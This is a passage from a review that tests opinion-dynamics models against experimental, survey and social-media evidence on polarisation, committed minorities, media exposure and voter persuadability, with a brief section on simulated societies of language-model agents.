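The experiments better support another assumption, that people with extreme opinions are hard to move. In *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*, Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022) asked people before and after an interaction whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and how strongly on a scale from 1 to 10. They found that people with extreme opinions changed much less than neutral people but did change, so a small openness describes them better than none.

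Confidence may affect how people respond to another person's answer more than the distance between their opinions does. In an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette that Starnini and colleagues describe, participants most often kept their own answer, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other person's. The difference in confidence between the two people, not the difference in opinion, determined which they did.

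In the relative-agreement model, extremists gain much of their power by passing on their certainty. There is little evidence that people do this. In the experiment of Moussaïd and colleagues, participants' confidence mostly stayed the same after an exchange. It rose by a point in some cases where the two participants' answers were close but their confidence levels were far apart. These were single exchanges about matters of fact, but certainty might build up over months of political conversation.

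### Movement towards one side

The largest body of evidence on the direction of opinion change concerns group polarisation. In a typical experiment, the members of a small group each state an opinion, then discuss the question freely and try to agree. According to Deffuant and colleagues, hundreds of experiments since the 1960s have found that the agreed opinion is generally more extreme than the average initial opinion. Groups move further in the direction most members already favoured.

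The setting strongly affects the shift. A time limit or a fixed procedure reduces it, and a very large room with tables arranged as in a classroom can remove or even reverse it. The psychologists Serge Moscovici and Willem Doise distinguish "warm" discussions, which lead to extreme agreement, from "cold" ones, which lead to an average. A model with a fixed rule of influence would need a different rule for each kind of discussion.

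Group polarisation resembles what happens in models where agents on each side listen more to their own side. But it has other possible causes, one being that a group's most extreme members are usually its most certain. Deffuant and colleagues cite evidence that groups do not become more extreme when their most extreme members are not the most certain, which supports the models with a few confident extremists.

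A group's average opinion can also shift because a majority forms and wins over the rest, without stubborn extremists or a bias toward one side. Gabbay (2020), in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, combines an online discussion experiment with a model in which majorities form and persist. Suppose three people start at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If the closest two agree on 0.85 and then win over the third, the group's average rises from 0.73 to 0.85. A group on the right is likely to have its majority on the right, so ordinary compromise can look like a bias.

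The exchange of arguments is a third possible mechanism. An experiment by Mäs and Flache, which Starnini and colleagues review, compared groups that exchanged only opinions with groups that exchanged only arguments. Arguments could explain polarisation without anyone moving away from an opponent's opinion, because people preferred arguments for the side they already leaned towards. Approval from others might also strengthen opinions, but Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, note that an attempt to measure this directly was inconclusive.

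Hobolt and co-workers tested group polarisation by recruiting people from a representative UK sample to discuss immigration policy on Zoom, with very little steering. Starnini and colleagues report that opinions became more extreme and dislike of the other side grew after discussions in like-minded groups, while dislike fell after discussions in mixed groups. In an electorate, like-minded discussions would push the two camps apart without helping either to win, unless one side held many more of them or many voters stood close to the line between the parties.

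People sometimes also move away from the other side. In a field experiment on Twitter, conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them content from the opposite camp. Starnini and colleagues call such backfire effects far from universal. Takács and colleagues looked for them without success. In their second study, they tried to make partners dislike each other by revealing a selfish choice in a game or an insulting message. People then moved away in 8.7% of exchanges, compared with 7.4% in the control condition. The test was mild, since these revelations lowered average liking only from 60 to 57 out of 100.

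The wording of an argument may produce a stronger asymmetry than its position. Keijzer and colleagues wrote some of their posts in terms of harm and fairness, which appeal more to the left, and others in terms of loyalty, authority and purity, which appeal more to the right. In the fitted model, the most left-wing and most right-wing readers moved towards any post that used their own side's vocabulary, however distant its position. The most right-wing readers always moved away from posts in the other vocabulary, while the most left-wing readers did so only when the post's position was more than about 36% of the scale from their own. Keijzer and colleagues had not registered this hypothesis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

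These results give some support to the idea that people are more open to opinions from their own side. They do not show an electorate in which everyone is more open to the right than to the left, or the reverse. None of the experiments measured separate thresholds for left and right. Takács and colleagues, for instance, recorded movement towards the source and pooled the data for sources on both sides. A direct test would present people near the centre with opinions equally far to their left and right and compare the shifts.

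### Turning a group with a committed minority

The best-known experiment on committed minorities is by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every exchange, two members typed a name for it without seeing each other's choice. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players did not know who their partner was or how large the group was.

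Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters' confederates, whom the players could not recognise, then all began typing the same new name and never stopped. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most players adopted it. One of the groups that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than a group that did not.

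The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. With only ten groups, the experiment puts the tipping threshold roughly between these two figures, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. The experimental threshold is well above the 10% of the binary agreement model.

They explain the result with a simple rule, which correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices. A player uses whichever name came up more often in the last 12 exchanges. Let C be the committed share, z the share of all names typed that are the new one, and f(z) the chance that the new name leads among 12 such names, with a coin toss settling ties. The group comes to rest where

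z = C + (1 − C)·f(z)

While C is below 24.2%, this equation has a solution at which less than a third of the names are new. Above 24.2% that solution disappears and the new name takes over. Their simulations gave the same figure. The threshold depends on how many exchanges people remember. It would be a little over 10% if they remembered only four, and about 40% if they remembered 100.

Unlike people with political views, the players had no reason to prefer one name to another. Centola and colleagues conclude that the threshold would rise only marginally if players valued agreement on the old name more than agreement on the new one. Solving the equation again shows that the size of the increase depends on how strong this preference is.

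| Value of the old name relative to the new | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| equal | 24% |
| slightly higher | 29% |
| twice as high | 43% |
| three times as high | 53% |

In the last row, no minority is large enough. Many voters strongly prefer one party, and they are closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

Voters also have much less to gain from matching others. The players lost money each time they disagreed with a partner, whereas a voter can disagree with the neighbours in a secret ballot without any penalty. The experiment is a better model of customs such as shaking hands or smoking in public, where people want to do what others expect. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that such customs can persist even when people share reasons to abandon them, because the first to change often suffers for it. A committed minority can overcome that obstacle,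 but the risk of going first is not the main obstacle to changing a vote.

The experiment also placed committed people on only one side, and the other participants didn't know they were committed. Political activists usually face opposing activists, and their listeners often know where they stand.

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, a racial justice organisation in the United States, to show its posts to about a million Facebook users. The posts appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each, all written by real users. Compared with no comments, opposing ones increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%, while supportive ones had little effect.

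Clicks do not reveal opinions, so the study also included a survey experiment with similar posts and comments. Opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. The effects did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, which counts against the idea that people ignore the other side. But all the posts were progressive, so the experiment cannot show whether progressive comments beneath a conservative post would be as effective.

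Two comments are enough to have an effect here because everyone who opens the comment section sees them. This fits Weisbuch's simulations, in which a minority's share of the conversation mattered more than its size. But the shift was modest, and the experiment did not test whether it lasted or whether repeated comments would increase it. The experiment also does not show a tipping threshold, since the effect did not depend on people converting one another.

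### Groups of language models

Some researchers replace the human participants with language models that talk to one another. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the naming experiment, found that committed minorities could overturn naming conventions in such groups too. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five extremist agents among 99 ordinary ones in a simulated congressional election. The researchers prompted the extremists to promote an outsider candidate, spread claims of fraud and never change their position. On 7-point scales, the population moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists when GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus generated the agents' replies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shift was 2.5 points in the first round but later fell to 0.9.

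The number of extremists hardly affected how far ordinary agents moved in Chen and colleagues' simulated financial crisis. The shift was 2.79 points with one extremist among 104 agents, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. One extremist may be enough, or the extremists may not have been the main cause. Chen and colleagues measured the shifts from a survey taken before any interaction and did not run the same discussions without extremists, so the description of the crisis or the discussion itself could have moved the agents. They did include a comparison without extremists in a repeated cooperation game, where extremists who never cooperated reduced cooperation among GPT-5.5 agents from 95% to 83%.

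These experiments show that agents exchanging text can respond to a persistent minority without a programmed threshold, and that the response varies between models. They are not evidence about voters, because a language model's reply depends on its training and the wording of its prompt, and the model has no long-standing party loyalty or friends to lose. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the results as direct evidence about human societies. The models differ threefold in their response, and nothing in the simulation indicates which of them, if any, responds as an electorate would.

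## Surveys and online networks as tests of the assumptions

Experimenters can choose which opinions people see, but outside the laboratory researchers must rely on data about whom people contact, what they say they agree with, what appears in their feeds and how they intend to vote. Each kind of data is relevant to asymmetric confidence, but none directly measures a confidence threshold.

### Ranges of contact on Reddit and Twitter

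Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, looked for lopsided ranges in online data. They gave each user an opinion x between 0 and 1, listed everyone the user had replied to or followed, and took the lowest opinion α and the highest opinion β on that list. From these they computed three numbers:

left offset γ = x − α

right offset δ = β − x

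asymmetry index s = (δ − γ)/(β − α)

The offsets correspond to the thresholds ε_l and ε_r. The index is positive if a user's contacts reach further right than left. A user at 0.40 whose contacts range from 0.30 to 0.70 has offsets of 0.10 and 0.30 and an index of 0.5. The calculation needs at least two contacts per user.

| Data | Link | Source of the opinion score | Users inside their contacts' range | Asymmetry index |
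|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, US politics, 2018–2020 | reply | text classifier, from anti-Trump to pro-Trump | 57–60% | large at both ends, pointing towards the middle |
| Twitter, Italian vaccine debate, March 2021 | reply | language model, from against to in favour | under 50% | large at both ends, pointing towards about 0.3 |
| Twitter, six US political topics, 2015–2020 | follow | political slant of the websites a user links to | generally over 80% | small everywhere |

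In all three data sets, users' contacts held opinions closer to their own than chance would produce. In the two reply networks, users with extreme opinions had lopsided ranges that extended towards the most common position in that debate. Hegselmann and Krause assumed the reverse in their model of opinion-dependent asymmetry, in which people on each side listen more to their own side.

However, a user near the end of the scale looks asymmetric even if they are equally open on both sides. For example, a user at 0.10 with a threshold of 0.25 on each side can find contacts only between 0 and 0.35. If their contacts fill that range, their index is 0.43, whereas the same user at 0.50 would score zero. Moderates also outnumber extremists in the reply networks, so even a user who replied to people at random would mostly reply towards the middle.

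Luan and colleagues checked for this with a randomised comparison. For each user, they picked another user's opinion at random and centred an interval on it, as wide as the first user's real range and shifted if it ran past the end of the scale. They then drew the same number of contacts from that interval. In both reply networks, the random contacts reproduced the broad pattern. Luan and colleagues conclude that the distribution of opinions and the limits of the scale explain a large part of the asymmetry, but they do not quantify it.

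The comparison produces such strong asymmetry because the index equals twice the distance from the user to the middle of the contacts' range, divided by the width of that range. In the random version, the middle is roughly a stranger's opinion. For a user at 0.10 whose contacts' range is 0.33 wide, the median width on Reddit in May 2018, a stranger at 0.50 gives an index of 2.4. The comparison can show that people choose contacts near themselves, but it is a poor test of whether they are more open to opinions on one side. Testing that would require random contacts drawn from equal distances to the user's left and right.

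Far-right Reddit users replied to moderates even more than the comparison predicted, while some groups in the vaccine debate had less lopsided ranges than it predicted. Luan and colleagues say these differences are hard to interpret without analysing what the users wrote.

People can also reply to someone without being influenced by them. A right-wing user who replies to twenty moderates to insult them has a wide left offset but may not be open to the left at all. The scores do not record hostility, so Luan and colleagues call their result bounded engagement and make no claim about influence. The follow network is better evidence of whom people listen to, because they usually follow accounts they agree with. The asymmetry almost disappeared in that network, although the random comparison predicted a good deal of asymmetry.

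The data do not show a sharp cut-off either. The number of contacts tended to fall with distance in opinion for about 75–87% of users, but it fell without any reversal for only 3–9%. Many users have too few contacts for the second figure to mean much.

### Agreement with political statements

Surveys avoid the problem of who happens to be available, because researchers choose the statements that people rate. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, surveyed 296 Americans in a pilot study and then a representative sample of 508. Respondents placed themselves and political statements on a scale from −50 (liberal) to 50 (conservative), and rated how strongly they agreed with the statements.

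Sabin-Miller and Harding (2025), in *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics*, combined more than 23,000 of these ratings. Agreement fell with the distance d between respondent and statement, in much the same way whether the statement was to the respondent's left or right. Their fitted line, with agreement also measured from −50 to 50, is

agreement = 22.46 − 0.78·d

Agreement turns into disagreement at a distance of about 29, which is 29% of the scale.

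The symmetry is evidence against a whole electorate being more open to one side, but much weaker evidence against opinion-dependent asymmetry. Most ratings of statements far to the respondent's right came from liberals, and most of those far to the left came from conservatives. If both groups are less open towards the opposite side, the combined curve falls equally steeply in both directions. Detecting this would require separate curves for liberals and conservatives.

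Half the respondents saw a party label on the statements ("A Democrat says..."). Sabin-Miller and Harding could not separate the label's effect from the effect of distance, because statements from a respondent's own party were mostly close to the respondent's views and statements from the other party were mostly far from them.

They then turned the ratings into a model of how opinions change. If g is a person's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, d is now the signed distance to a statement and a is the agreement with it, the simplest version is

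dg/dt = a·d·(1 − g²)

People move towards statements they agree with and away from those they disagree with, and they move more slowly near the ends of the opinion scale. The next table shows the result of applying the fitted line to this rule, alongside the shifts in the second Groningen experiment of Takács and colleagues, described in the previous section.

| Distance, % of the scale | Fitted agreement | Movement in the model, relative to a distance of 10 | Average shift in the experiment |
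|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 50 | −16.5 | −5.6 | 6.6 |
| 75 | −36.0 | −18 | 12.8 |

In the model, statements from the other side repel people far more strongly than nearby statements attract them, so the population moves to the two extremes. Takács and colleagues found no such repulsion in their experiment. People can evidently disagree with a view without moving away from it, so a curve of how much people agree with statements does not show how those statements change their opinions.

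In February 2025, Sabin-Miller and Harding tested the prediction of growing extremism by asking respondents for their current position and the one they remembered holding a year earlier. The average change was close to zero, with a slight movement towards the centre. Memory is an unreliable record of past opinions, but the result does not support the simplest model.

A version of the model with six extra parameters roughly reproduces the actual distribution of opinions among Democrats, Republicans and independents. It limits the effect of very distant statements, gives more weight to statements from a person's own party, and pulls everyone slightly towards the centre and towards their party's average. Sabin-Miller and Harding consider so many free parameters undesirable and call for experiments to measure each effect.

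The survey and the network study conflict less than they seem to, because people who are equally open on both sides will still have lopsided contacts if they are near the end of the scale or if most other people are on one side of them. The survey measures how respondents reacted to statements they had to rate, while the network study measures which of the available people users chose to contact. Neither measures how far anyone's opinion moved as a result.

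### Who sees the other side

Unequal exposure can have the same effect as unequal confidence. In the example with minorities of 2% and 8%, moderates ended up on the side of the smaller minority when they met the larger one a tenth as often as expected from its size.

In the American survey, liberals said they saw mostly centrist and moderately left-wing content from sources aligned with the Democrats, and very little from the Republican side. Conservatives reported seeing mostly Republican content that matched their views, but also a considerable amount of left-wing content. Both sides reported seeing a more extreme version of their opponents than their opponents reported seeing of themselves. These answers are recollections, given at the end of a 25-minute survey.

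Facebook's records suggest a different asymmetry. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, analysed aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They found that a substantial part of the political news on the platform was consumed only by conservatives, and that no comparable part was consumed only by liberals. This does not contradict the survey outright, since a conservative may read sites that no liberal visits and still hear liberal views on television.

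González-Bailón and colleagues also reported that audiences became more segregated after Facebook's algorithm had selected what to show them. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, disputes this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. The increase appears when the analysis groups links by website, but not when it treats each link separately. A site such as YouTube hosts both far-left and far-right material, so an average for the whole site makes its audience look mixed. His objection is convincing on the role of the algorithm, but it does not affect the finding that part of the news has a conservative-only audience. He also notes that, compared with a similar study from 2015, liberals now seem to see far more content from the other side and conservatives less.

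In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether such exposure changes opinions by altering it in an experiment with 23,377 consenting users from September to December 2020. Before the experiment, the median American user received 50.4% of content from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from the other side. The experiment reduced the like-minded share to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how they rated the candidates. The results did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives.

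Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is a small amount for three months of altered exposure. But most of the content that replaced like-minded posts came from politically mixed sources, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of hearing more from opponents. It also does not exclude the slow drift that many models predict. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations every three months would have been too small to detect. It would add up to 0.8 over four years if it continued at the same rate, but nobody has shown that it would.

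### Who can be moved

In most of the models in the earlier sections, nearly all agents are persuadable and a few are committed. American surveys suggest something closer to the reverse. In a New York Times/Siena poll during the 2024 presidential campaign, 48% supported Donald Trump and 47% Kamala Harris. According to Siena College Research Institute's *Who is Kamala Harris?*, 84% of these voters were not open to voting for the other candidate. Even fewer voters actually switch. CBS News reports from exit polls that only 4% of Hillary Clinton's 2016 voters chose Trump in 2020.

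If the 84% applied about equally to both candidates, each had a committed group of around 40% of the electorate. With committed groups that large on both sides, the two-option models have no tipping threshold, and each side can gain only gradually. But ruling out a candidate during a campaign is a weaker commitment than never changing one's mind, and a voter who would never switch may still not vote.

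*Partisan preferences remain stable as decisive voters remain persuadable* (Ebanks, 2026) uses six YouGov surveys of registered voters from November 2020 to December 2025, with 16,060 total respondents. The period included the attack on the Capitol, the Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Trump's return to office. Standard theories predict that such events shift voters' party preferences in elections to Congress, but overall preferences remained stable. Ebanks also finds a shrinking group of persuadable voters who base their choice on different issues from committed partisans and who decide close elections.

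A small group can matter a great deal when margins are narrow. If 16% of voters are persuadable and their split changes from 50:50 to 55:45, the margin between the candidates changes by 1.6 percentage points. CBS News notes that fractions of a point decided the pivotal states in both 2016 and 2020. In the electoral models, persuadable voters are those near the voting line, so reaching them matters more for a committed minority than moving the average opinion.

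Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that the stability may not last. In October, YouGov's *Democrats lead by double digits in each of the two new ways* (2026) put Democratic candidates 8 points ahead among registered voters and at least 10 points ahead among likely voters. At the end of that month, the *National Pre-election Study* (2026) found a House vote of 53% to 44% among 3,915 likely voters. YouGov's larger lead among likely voters shows that part of the Democratic advantage came from differences in who intended to vote. Bounded-confidence models usually omit turnout, so a modeller fitting one to these results could mistake a change in turnout for a drift in opinion.

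Voters are less fixed where there are more parties. When the 2024 British election was called, only 43% of people had definitely made up their minds, according to YouGov's *Most only became certain of how they would vote*. The Liberal Democrats won 13% of the vote and have polled between 12% and 17% since. Yet YouGov's *Most common reasons for voting Lib Dem are the party’s values* found that two years after the election, only 54% of the party's voters still intended to support it, while roughly as many new supporters had replaced those who left. In simulations by Mathias and colleagues, the overall distribution of moderates also stayed stable while individuals kept changing their opinions. This resemblance does not show that British voters change their minds for the same reason.

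### Scales, inferred thresholds and rival explanations

A confidence threshold of 0.25 means something only on a particular scale, and these studies use several. Even in the American survey, the choice of scale changes who counts as left or right. Sabin-Miller and colleagues compared people's general self-placement with an average of their views on ten policies. The best-fitting line is

policy score = 0.52 × self-placement − 8.0

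Two people who place themselves at −30 and 30 are 60 points apart, but their expected policy scores are −23.6 and 7.6, 31 points apart. They could be too far apart to influence each other by self-placement but close enough by policy score. Someone who calls themselves slightly conservative, at 10, has an expected policy score of −2.8. If everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates at the ends of the scale, this person votes for the right based on self-placement and for the left based on policy score.

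Opinions are also hard to measure precisely. When respondents placed themselves twice in the same survey, their two answers differed by 5.25 points out of 100 on average. In the Facebook experiment of Keijzer and colleagues, the fitted curve's largest shift for a single post was about 4 points. Averaging over many people can reveal an effect of that size, but comparing one person's answers before and after a conversation cannot.

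Such errors would also hide a sharp threshold. Suppose people listen to everything within 29 points and ignore the rest, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the upper limit that Sabin-Miller and colleagues estimate. About 84% of people would be listening at a measured distance of 21 points and about 16% at 37 points, so the average response would appear to decline smoothly.

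Another problem with the ranges on Reddit and Twitter is that they depend on how active a user is. If a user would talk to anyone within a certain range, and contacts are spread evenly across it, three contacts will cover half of it on average and twenty will cover 90%. In the Italian vaccine data, users with at least two contacts averaged 3.3. Many of them may have been open to a much wider range of opinions than their replies suggest.

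Even with perfect measurements, different explanations could fit the same data. To reproduce the actual distribution of opinions, Sabin-Miller and Harding assumed that content from the other party affects Democrats 40% more than their reported exposure implies and Republicans 45% less. They suggest that respondents misjudged what they saw, but point out that changing the strength of influence would be mathematically equivalent. Republicans may therefore overestimate how much Democratic content they see, or they may be less open to it than Democrats are to Republican content, and only the latter would be asymmetric confidence. Givi and colleagues' check against House elections had a similar weakness, since past margins alone might have predicted which seats changed hands.

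Following the same people over time could help separate these explanations. The Reddit data cover 24 months, and some of the researchers who collected them had already tried to estimate how users' opinions responded to the people they talked to. Luan and colleagues report that this gave only limited support to bounded-confidence updating, and that opinions may change for reasons the platform never recorded, such as offline conversations.
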